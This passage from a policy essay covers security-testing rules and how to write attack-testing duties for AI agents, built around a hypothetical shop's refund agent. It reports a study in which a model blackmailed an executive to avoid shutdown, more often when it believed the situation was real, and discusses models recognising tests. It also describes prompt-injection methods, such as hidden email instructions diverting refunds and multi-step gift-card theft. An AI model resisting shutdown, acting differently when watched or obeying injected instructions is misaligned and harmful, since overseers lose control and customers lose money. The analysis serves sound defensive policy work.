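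Companies can make repeated tests more independent by changing the tool, the starting point or the attacker's goal. An AI agent's repeated tests may be more independent than an ordinary scanner's, because the agent can choose a different route on each run and its developer may improve it between runs. But if the agent keeps returning to the same promising login page, it is still repeating much of the same test.

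The same problem affects comparisons between AI and human testers. Suppose researchers plant 100 flaws in a copy of the booking service, and people find 50 while an AI system finds 40. These totals don't show whether the company should use both. The AI system adds only speed and a lower price if people also found all 40 of its flaws, but if there is no overlap, the two together find 90. A useful comparison would list which flaws each side found, the number of false alarms, and the time needed to check them. It would also repeat the AI test several times, because a company that plans to run it monthly needs to know how many new flaws the later runs find.

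The best balance of cost and coverage for a service like this is probably frequent automated attacks plus an occasional test by skilled people who focus on what the tools miss. FedRAMP's rules allow this combination but don't require it under 20x.

### Whether continuous evidence becomes a new ritual

A company can learn to produce good results continuously, much as it learned to prepare for a yearly assessment. It might write checks that are easy to pass, or test whether a log exists but not whether anyone would notice signs of an intruder in it. An automated check can then repeat the same mistake every three days, and the repeated results can make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

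Agency staff may also see fewer of the results. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) encourages agencies to filter the data automatically. It recommends that they generally review only weaknesses with a harm rating above 2 that are overdue or that the company has accepted. This could help agencies that struggled to show they had read the old monthly reports, since staff would have less to read.

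But it also gives companies an incentive to choose low ratings. If the booking company rates an exposed, exploitable weakness 3, the company has 16 days to act, and the agency should look at the weakness if it becomes overdue. If the company rates the weakness 2, it has 48 days and the agency will normally not look. Underrating would be much riskier for the company if an assessor checked a random sample of the weaknesses rated 2.

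FedRAMP has anticipated some of these problems. Companies must treat a failure of their detection process, such as a check that silently stops running, as a weakness to fix. An out-of-date description of a security measure also counts as a weakness. FedRAMP strongly discourages companies from running a separate process just to produce compliance reports, unless it takes its data directly from the teams that maintain the service. Those teams have their own reasons to want accurate data, so the reports are more likely to reflect the service's actual security.

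FedRAMP also tells assessors to examine the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just review documents or screenshots. The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* (2025) barred assessors from recommending whether a service should be approved. FedRAMP would decide that from their findings. This is a good way to reduce the pressure on assessors, because clients can no longer pay them for a favourable recommendation.

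However, companies still normally hire their own assessors, and FedRAMP describes direct assessment by its own staff as "extremely rare". Assessors may also advise the companies they assess, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. Such advice can speed up improvements, but an assessor may be reluctant to criticise a check they suggested earlier.

Penalties can also encourage ritual. In April 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed revoking the certification of a company that failed five times in 12 months to share its monitoring data or hold the monthly meeting with agencies. The proposal applied to companies still using the older monitoring process. A company that held every meeting and shared a long list of unrepaired weaknesses would have had no failures. The penalty has a purpose because agencies need the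 data, but it encourages punctual reporting more than repair.

FedRAMP's safeguards mostly test whether a company does what it says it does. They are worse at revealing attack routes the company never thought to describe, and finding those routes is the main reason to let an outsider attack the system. FedRAMP could measure this gap by having testers plant harmless flaws in the services of a few consenting companies and counting the days until the companies' own checks reported them. The results would give a realistic value of *d* for each kind of flaw. They would also show which kinds the checks miss however often they run, and human testers would be most useful for finding those.

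## AI agents: present testing rules and what attack tests can show

The EU requires developers of the most capable AI models to attack-test them. A business that connects such a model to its email and refund systems has no comparable duty under AI law, although that connection creates much of the danger to its customers. In large competitions in 2025 and 2026, attackers made every agent they targeted take harmful actions. Passing an attack test is weaker evidence of security for an agent than for ordinary software.

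Suppose the ceramics shop buys a customer-service agent. One company develops the underlying language model. A software vendor adds instructions and tools and sells the finished agent. The shop connects it to the support inbox, the order database and the refund page, and lets it refund up to $200 without human approval.

### Who must attack-test AI today

The clearest testing duty is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and conduct and document adversarial testing. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects the duty to apply to only a few companies.

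The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out the details. The code is voluntary, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET, but regulators presume that a developer who follows it is complying with the Act (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Developers who follow it must examine at least four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office their test results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

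The code gives red teaming only as an example of an evaluation method, alongside question sets and simulations. FedRAMP's 20x rules treat penetration tests much the same way. A developer still can't drop attack tests entirely, because Article 55 names them.

The rules on outside evaluators are stronger than in most of the older regimes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers must have independent external evaluators assess a model unless it is comparably safe to one already assessed or they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. After release, developers must generally give some outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Unlike banks' testers, these evaluators have a right to publish their findings, and developers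 normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

These duties are a poor fit for the shop's agent, because a stolen refund isn't a systemic risk. Developers must consider how a model behaves when it has tools, so they may well test it inside a sample agent, but they won't test it with this shop's inbox and refund page.

Article 15 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in certain decisions about education or justice, or as a safety component of a regulated product. It requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't name an attack test (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

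Article 15 doesn't apply yet either. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law postponing it took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives standards bodies time to explain how companies can comply. The standards they write could still add an attack test.

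The adopted EU law also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the duty begins, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that replaces the model in an older agent will therefore have to decide whether the change is significant and, like a merchant under the card rules, will have a financial reason to decide that it is not.

The European standards body ETSI comes closest to requiring the organisations that deploy AI systems to test them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, was developed from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Under the standard, developers "shall" security-test whatever they release, and deploying organisations "shall" test it before use, with the developer's support. The standard only recommends independent testers and new tests after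 major updates. It also recommends that developers share their findings with deploying organisations, but it has no provision for sending them to a regulator. It doesn't specify that the testing must include an attack or how long it should last. European standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

US states have asked mainly for disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they involve outside evaluators. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act instead can protect a company from liability for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including red teaming. This avoids punishing companies for testing but leaves testing voluntary.

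Three federal proposals would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended actions by their models. The bills target frontier developers, so they would probably do little to make the shop test its agent.

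NIST is working on agents more directly. In August 2025 it proposed AI versions of its SP 800-53 controls, including some for agents, and in February 2026 it started an initiative on agent standards. A version for agents could make the penetration testing control, CA-8, much more specific. Like the existing catalogue, it would bind only organisations required by law or contract to follow it.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires on attack tests | Status in December 2026 |
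|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55, EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | Conduct and document adversarial tests | In force |
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Resistance to attack, with no test named | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EN 304 223 | Developers and organisations that deploy AI | Security tests before release and before use | Voluntary |
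| California's frontier AI law | The largest developers | Disclosure of risk assessments | In force |
| Texas's AI law | Developers and deployers | Nothing, but testing can support a defence | In force |
| Three federal proposals | Frontier developers | Evaluations overseen by a new regulator | Not law |

### The company between the duties

The binding testing duties in this table don't cover the shop's agent. The model's developer must test for systemic risks, which don't include bad refunds. The vendor's product is for customer service, which isn't normally a high-risk use. The shop is a "deployer", and only the voluntary standard calls for it to test.

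Dividing the work this way also splits the knowledge a tester needs between the model developer and the shop. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model developers have more technical expertise but can't foresee risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular setting. The shop knows that its agent can refund $200 without approval. It doesn't know how the model treats an instruction hidden in an email, and none of its eight employees is likely to find out.

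If the shop started using the same agent to screen job applicants, it would legally become the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk areas. The vendor would then have to tell the shop about known failures and give it technical access for testing, unless the vendor had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor can therefore easily avoid this duty, and the shop may learn this only after buying the agent.

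Under the revised Act, the AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company makes both the agent and its model. For high-risk agents that need an outside assessment, the Commission chooses the assessment body and the company pays it. The older regimes mostly lack this arrangement. The Gujarat experiment is a reason to expect more honest reports when companies don't choose their assessors. Few agents are likely to need this kind of assessment, so the effect will be small at first.

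Older rules can also apply to agents. If an agent can reach card data, the systems it uses may fall within a merchant's yearly penetration test, and a bank supervisor could approve a test that targets an agent involved in payments. But card testers mostly look for ways to break into a system, so they might find the agent's server secure without testing whether a dishonest email could mislead the agent.

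### How attackers hijack an agent

Ordinary software usually keeps its commands separate from the data it processes. But an agent's language model receives its operator's instructions, customer messages, documents and tool outputs as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into that stream. For example, a customer could email a shop's agent about a broken bowl and add, in white text on a white background, that the manager has approved a refund to another card.

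The attacker doesn't have to contact the agent. The same text could sit in a product review that the agent reads a week later while answering someone else. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a real flaw of this type, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Before Microsoft fixed the flaw, a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything.

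A hijacked chatbot may produce misleading text, but a hijacked agent can run code, send files or move money, depending on its tools. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, compare hijacking an agent to the confused deputy, an old security problem in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its own authority. The attacker doesn't need to steal the shop's password for the refund page, because the agent already has access.

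An attack can also consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, an attacker might ask the agent to find an order, then to update its contact address, then to send a replacement gift card to that address. Staff do each of these things every day, so a filter that checks one action at a time would probably allow all three, and the attacker would get someone else's gift card. Qi and colleagues also warn that a small error early in a task can lead to a serious action later, so a tester has to follow the whole sequence.

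### Success means a harmful action

In a traditional penetration test, success usually means access to something the tester shouldn't be able to reach, such as the order database. An attack on an agent can succeed without this access. Allahbakhsh and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. The attacker plants instructions in material the assistant will read, without entering any computer or stealing a password. The assistant then marks a serious incident as minor, so no human looks at it.

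Under one proposed definition, an attack succeeds when someone could feasibly make the system behave in a way that defeats one of its purposes. The tester has to state in advance what the attacker can do and which behaviour counts as failure. For a shop whose agent handles refunds, failure could be any refund on an order that doesn't qualify for one. The tester would then check the refund ledger as well as the server logs.

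This definition also excludes ordinary mistakes. If the agent misreads a date and refunds an honest customer, the shop has a quality problem, but nobody has attacked it. The misreading becomes a security weakness if a customer can reliably cause it by writing the date in an odd format.

The shop would still need a conventional penetration test, because the agent depends on passwords, servers and cloud services like any other software. An attacker who steals the vendor's administrator password does not need to manipulate the agent. The behavioural test therefore adds to the cost of security.

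### What large red-teaming competitions found

The best public evidence on agents comes from competitions that pay people to attack them. In spring 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran one against 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, such as handling private records or making financial transactions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules.

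That is a success rate of about 3%. The rate counts early failures by people who later succeeded, and repeated use of attacks that already worked, so it does not measure the chance that a determined attacker will get through. The researchers then collected some of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models. For most of the forbidden actions, nearly all the agents performed the action within 10 to 100 attempts. Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for.

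*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition with a stricter definition of success. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Across 13 models, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. If the attempts were spread evenly across models, about 100 succeeded against even the most resistant one.

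Both competitions used scenarios built by the organisers, not real businesses, and participants could try repeatedly without risking arrest. A real shop might block an address after 20 strange emails. But a criminal seeking money may be more patient than a volunteer, and can practise on a private copy of the agent before contacting the shop.

### When the attacker adapts to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. This is quick and makes results easy to compare, but it favours the defence, because its designers may have built it with those attacks in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could study each one and change their methods. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more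 than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Some of these defences were designed to stop users from obtaining forbidden answers, not to stop agents from being hijacked. The researchers also had more skill and computing power than a typical thief. Still, the gap is so large that a low score against a fixed set of attacks is very little evidence of how a defence would perform against a capable opponent.

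NIST staff reported a similar gap on a smaller scale in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). They tested an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in simulated workplaces. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After red teamers developed new attacks against that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time, although the agent had not changed.

Developers also publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, includes a Gray Swan test of prompt injection that allowed different numbers of attempts. The last column below shows what the results would have been if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

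| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded at least once | If every attempt were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

A developer that reported only the first row would make the model look much safer than it is against someone who keeps trying. If the attempts had been independent, almost all the attacks would have succeeded by the hundredth attempt. More than a third never did, so the model was apparently much harder to hijack in some situations than in others. A tester who identifies those situations gives the owner more useful information than an average would.

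The comparison comes from Anthropic's own report about a product it sells, although an outside company ran the test. Anthropic deserves some credit for including the rows that look worse. The results are a year old and several newer models have replaced this one, so the percentages are more useful as an example of how to report a test than as evidence about agents on sale now.

### What 300 failed attacks can prove

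Suppose a tester sends the shop's agent 300 attacks, picked at random from a large collection, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. When there are no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same bound.

A rate of 1% would allow ten successes in 1,000 hostile attempts. At up to $200 per refund, the shop could lose $2,000, which it would probably survive. An agent that can transfer $50,000 would need a much lower rate. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, too many for a person writing emails but feasible for an automated tool.

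The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tester's sample, but an attacker looks for messages that work. If 1 in 1,000 possible messages can hijack the agent, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing them all. A criminal who tries 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it at every shop with the same agent until somebody notices.

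More random attempts reduce this problem only slowly. Fifty attempts by a skilled tester who studies the agent's answers and adjusts the next message may reveal more than 5,000 by a tool. If that tester also fails, the result is good evidence, but it doesn't provide an upper bound. Its strength depends on how good the tester was and how long they had, so a report on an agent should include both.

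### The same attack can give different results

An attack that works on ordinary software usually works again if nothing has changed. But a language model normally generates its words partly at random, so an agent may refuse a malicious instruction on one attempt and follow it on the next. In the NIST experiment, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 57% to 80% when the red team tried each one 25 times instead of once.

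Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate describes one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it, so they suggest averaging several runs. They add that the rate depends on whether the attacks suit the application. A banking chatbot tested with questions about explosives might get an excellent score that doesn't measure how it handles accounts.

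The variation makes retests harder to interpret. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time and the vendor claims to have repaired the weakness. One failed attempt proves almost nothing, because the attack would have failed 80% of the time without any repair. The tester needs 14 failures in a row before the chance of getting that result from an unrepaired system falls below 5% (0.8^14 ≈ 0.04). Even then, the vendor may have blocked only that wording, so the tester should also try new versions of the attack.

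The European Commission's code for the most capable models takes some of this into account. Its examples of good evidence include large enough samples and repeated runs under different conditions. It also suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from real use. These practices would be sensible for anyone testing an agent, but the code applies only to the few companies that sign it.

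### An agent may change soon after its test

A change to the shop's agent could make last month's test results out of date. The model developer may release a new version, and the vendor may switch to it or rewrite the agent's instructions, all without the shop's control. The shop itself might add a tool that reads suppliers' invoices, which would give attackers another place to hide instructions.

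A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Zou and colleagues found only a weak link between how well an agent resisted attacks and its model's size or general ability. Srivastava and colleagues recommend repeating red teaming, especially when the structure of an application changes. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. It also requires developers and deployers to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which would be a useful check on a vendor that switches models without notice.

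The same agent may behave differently with different people. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. After Anthropic improved the system, it performed much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. This is only one anecdote, but it is a good reason to test the shop's agent on the kinds of people who will write to it, including customers who try to get bowls for free.

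### Whether the model recognises the test

Banks don't tell their defenders about a threat-led test because people who know they are being watched often behave better. An AI model can also behave better even if nobody tells it that it is being tested, because test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names, tidy inboxes and temptations to misbehave that come unusually early.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. The researchers asked the models directly, so the study shows that models can recognise tests, but not that they act on this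 in practice. Gardhouse and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that agents behave differently when they expect monitoring.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) provides some evidence for that claim. In a simulated company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the difference. The experiment also tested the model's own behaviour without an outside attacker.

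The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. The EU code lists the ability to detect evaluation among the possible sources of systemic risk.

An agent that recognises attack tests could appear much safer than it is. Suppose the shop's agent recognises 90% of a tester's emails as tests and refuses every malicious instruction in them, but follows 5% of the malicious instructions it takes to be real. The tester would measure a success rate of 0.5%, while criminals whose emails looked genuine would succeed 5% of the time. Sending 30,000 emails instead of 300 would make the tester's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

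More realistic tests would reduce the error. The tester could write from ordinary addresses, refer to real orders placed for the test, and spread the attacks among weeks of normal customer mail. The tester could also send the same attacks in an obviously artificial form and compare the two success rates. A large gap would suggest that the agent's behaviour depends on whether the situation looks like a test. Similar rates would be only mildly reassuring, because the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

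## How a testing duty for AI agents could be written

A law for AI agents would have to settle the same six questions as the older regimes, from what testers attack to what happens when a repair fails. Researchers have written detailed proposals for auditing the few companies that develop the most advanced models. It is harder to write a rule for the ceramics shop, which gives another company's agent access to its customers' money. Such a rule would probably work best if testing increased with the agent's powers, the vendor did most of the testing, and the agent lost any power attackers could abuse until someone fixed the weakness.

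### Scope based on the agent's powers

Existing AI laws set their scope by the model's capabilities, the kind of use or the size of the developer. None of these is a good guide to what the shop's agent could do to a customer. The card rules are a better precedent, because they cover systems from which an attacker could reach card data, however small the business. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through their users' accounts, proposes a similar approach. An agent would have to meet a higher standard for certification if it takes actions rather than only processing information, and a higher one still if any of those actions is irreversible, involves significant money, has legal effects or could harm outsiders.

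For the shop, such a scale might look like this:

| What the agent can do | Example | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| Draft text that a person checks | Suggests replies for staff to send | None |
| Read private data or send messages unaided | Answers questions about orders | The vendor runs automated attacks and keeps the results |
| Spend money within a limit | Gives refunds of up to $200 | An outside tester also attacks the product |
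| Take large or irreversible actions | Pays invoices of up to $50,000 | A supervisor also approves the scope and the tester before the agent goes live |

The spending limit should include a daily total. An agent that can refund $200 at a time with no daily limit could pay out $100,000 overnight if an attacker hijacked it 500 times.

If the testing duty depends on an agent's powers, companies have a reason to understate them, so the tester should start by checking what the agent can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a red-teaming phase that compares an agent's declared permissions with its actual ones and looks for undeclared tools.

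Limiting an agent's powers may matter more than testing them. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts identified and ranked the field's priorities. They ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. Gekker and several colleagues work for companies that sell red teaming or agent monitoring, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand those markets. The order still seems right, because nobody has to test a power that the agent doesn't have.

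### Dividing the work between developer, vendor and shop

The duty to test should fall on the company that can fix what the tests find. The model's developer would attack the model inside several sample agents, publish the attacks' success rates for different numbers of attempts, and warn vendors before changing the model. That warning should cover small changes too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers have switched to weaker versions of a model when their systems were overloaded, without telling its evaluators.

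The vendor would test the finished agent with every tool it offers. The shop would declare which tools it has switched on and use only combinations the vendor has tested. If the shop connected a tool of its own, such as its accounting software, it would be responsible for testing the agent with that tool.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the deploying organisation a larger role. In that scheme, the organisation selects the models and tools, sets the policies, issues the agent's login details and takes operational responsibility. This fairly describes a bank with its own software department, but the shop mostly accepts the vendor's settings. A rule could follow DORA and require the vendor's contract to guarantee cooperation with any test the customer must carry out.

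When customers rely on the vendor's test, a single poor test can mislead all of them. FedRAMP faces the same problem when agencies reuse an assessment. The more customers a product has, therefore, the more closely somebody should check its tester.

### Who chooses the tester

A vendor that chooses its own tester can start quickly and hire someone who knows the product, but it can also hire someone who finds little. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly when researchers assigned their audits and paid them from a common pool. Bank supervisors use a milder safeguard, letting the bank propose a tester but requiring their approval.

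Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They suggest paying auditors through insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy, but recommend none of these because the evidence is thin. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, would bar evaluators from having other significant business with the developer or accepting pay that depends on their findings, but it appears to let the developer choose the evaluator.

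Researchers also disagree about how far to rely on a company's own staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how internal auditors could provide assurance about matters such as access controls, monitoring and release decisions. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit, on its own, too dependent on the company to be credible.

Another dispute is whether a few evaluators should work inside a company or many should test from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) favours giving evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In a pilot in March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is a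 good result for three weeks' work by one person, but it comes from a single engagement.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, show that the value of inside access depends on what an audit is trying to find out. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. Inside access helped less than more queries and computing power in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, but it was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others.

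A tester can see from outside whether a shop's agent paid a refund it shouldn't have, so many realistic attempts are probably more useful than access to the model's internals. For products that can spend money, a reasonable compromise on who chooses the tester would be for the regulator to draw three qualified firms at random and the vendor to pick one. A levy on all vendors would pay for the work.

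### When to test again

A rule that requires testing after changes fits AI agents better than one that sets a fixed date, because a vendor can replace most of an agent between two yearly tests. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, however. Illinois's SB 315, for instance, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Charnock and colleagues. A rule based on changes can be more exact than the card rules, which refer only to a "significant change", because an agent's model version, tools and permissions can be listed and the rule can specify which changes to them require a test.

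Researchers disagree about how much reassessment a change should trigger. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the developer repeat the whole certification whenever the agent's specifications or surroundings change. A vendor that adjusts its agent every week would then need 52 certificates a year. Brundage and colleagues would instead match the type of check to the speed of change, with automated monitoring of behaviour, a review after a major release or serious incident, and a deep assessment once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as governance. Each certificate would name the conditions it depends on and become invalid when they change. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment of frontier developers and regard periodic reviews as a stopgap.

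A cheaper method is available for ordinary agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every successful attack into an automated test that each new version must pass before release. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) explains that without such tests, a red team may find a weakness once and nobody then tests later versions the same way. A rule could require both these automated tests and new attacks by people.

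| Change to the agent | Rerun of past attacks | New attacks by a skilled tester |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor rewrites its instructions | Yes | Only if the rerun gets worse results |
| The vendor switches to another model | Yes | Yes, in a short test |
| The agent starts reading a new source of outside text | Yes | Yes |
| The agent gains a new power or a higher spending limit | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing changes for 12 months | Yes | Yes |

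The rule should also set a minimum size for the rerun. If an attack's success rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a rerun of 300 attempts would show about six successes instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rerun of 3,000 attempts would show about 60 instead of 30, which would rarely happen by chance.

### Repairs and retests

Banks and card merchants face no fixed repair deadline, while FedRAMP's 2018 rules gave cloud companies at least 30 days. For AI agents, the first deadline should be for containing the danger, perhaps within a day, because switching off an agent's ability to issue refunds, for example, takes minutes. Making the model resist a manipulative email can take much longer, and sometimes nobody will know how to do it.

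The most reliable repairs will often be outside the model. If the payment software only allows refunds to the card that paid for the order, no email to the agent can change where the refund goes. A tester can check this restriction as in any other program. If the vendor trains the model to reject requests for refunds to other cards, retesting takes much longer.

A tight deadline for the full repair could make things worse, since a vendor in a hurry may simply block the phrase the tester used. Keeping the power switched off until the product passes a retest would be simpler. The vendor then has a commercial reason to work quickly and gains nothing from a careless fix. A supervisor could compare the first test with the retest using measures that Qi and colleagues recommend: the attack success rate, the number of leaks of private information, the number of tool calls that break the agent's permissions,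 and the completeness of the logs.

### Who sees the results

A supervisor should get the full report, but it is less clear how much the public should see. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators of frontier developers to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would control the text, and the developer could remove only sensitive information. The developer would then publish its plan for acting on the recommendations. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a standard summary to everyone else.

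A short public record would probably be enough for an agent that shops use. It could state which of the agent's powers the tester examined, how long the test lasted, how often attacks succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts, and whether the repairs passed. The attack messages that succeeded should stay private at first so that thieves can't copy them, but other vendors should receive them quickly. Gekker and colleagues point out that when one organisation discovers a failure or an attack, others often don't learn of it until it happens to them.

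The regulator should publish its own criteria too. In the United States, a group led by the National Security Agency has developed a framework for voluntary reviews, in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration decided not to publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calling the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Published criteria could still be burdensome, but small vendors would know how to meet them.

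### Limits on use when a repair fails

A complete ban on a product is often too drastic to be a believable threat, as the GCC High case suggests. It also affects every user at once. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026 under an export control order.

An agent's powers are separate settings, so a regulator can restrict one and leave the rest. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes software that does this automatically. If a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets and the markets then become chaotic, the test evidence no longer applies. The software then lowers the agent's trading limit, requires human approval or allows it only to make recommendations. The agent can regain its powers when new evidence supports them. The software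 also rechecks queued orders, because an order approved under the old limit may exceed the new one. Shajari tested the design only on trading, with a simulated broker, and does not claim that it prevents harmful behaviour in general.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes publishing every withdrawal of permission so that insurers, regulators and operators see the same status. That would help a shop whose vendor was slow to tell it about a failed test.

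Human approval is a useful limit only if the human reads the request. An employee who has approved 40 refunds in a row will probably approve the next one without reading it. The tester could check whether employees are reading requests by slipping a few bad ones into the queue.

### The refund agent gains access to email

Suppose the ceramics shop had started more cautiously, with an agent that answered customers only in a chat window on its website. The agent could look up orders and refund up to $200, and an outside tester had examined the vendor's product with those powers enabled. The shop now wants the agent to handle its support inbox too.

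The risk changes even though the refund limit stays the same. The inbox is a new source of hostile instructions, as Surapani and colleagues point out. It also contains other customers' addresses and complaints, and the agent can now send messages to strangers. Two rows of the retesting table apply because the agent gains a source of outside text and a new power.

The vendor's software keeps the email tool switched off until the product has a valid test for chat, refunds and email together. This is easier to enforce than requiring each shop to report its plans. If the vendor has already tested that combination on the current model, the shop can start the same day once it confirms that it uses the tested settings. Otherwise, the vendor chooses a tester from the regulator's shortlist. The model's developer shares what it knows about the model's weaknesses. If the shop agrees to host the test,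 it provides genuine orders that the tester has placed.

The tester first checks whether the agent can open mailboxes other than the support inbox. The tester then runs the old attacks on the chat window, followed by new ones in ordinary-looking emails, attachments and forwarded threads, some of them spread over several days.

Everyone involved would agree before testing on what counts as failure. A rule that allowed no successful attacks would fail nearly every agent, judging by the competitions in which attackers beat all their targets, so the limit on successful attacks would depend on the harm they could cause.

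| What an attacker makes the agent do | How often the rule allows it |
|---|---|
| Send a refund to a card that did not pay for the order | Never |
| Send one customer's details to somebody else | Never |
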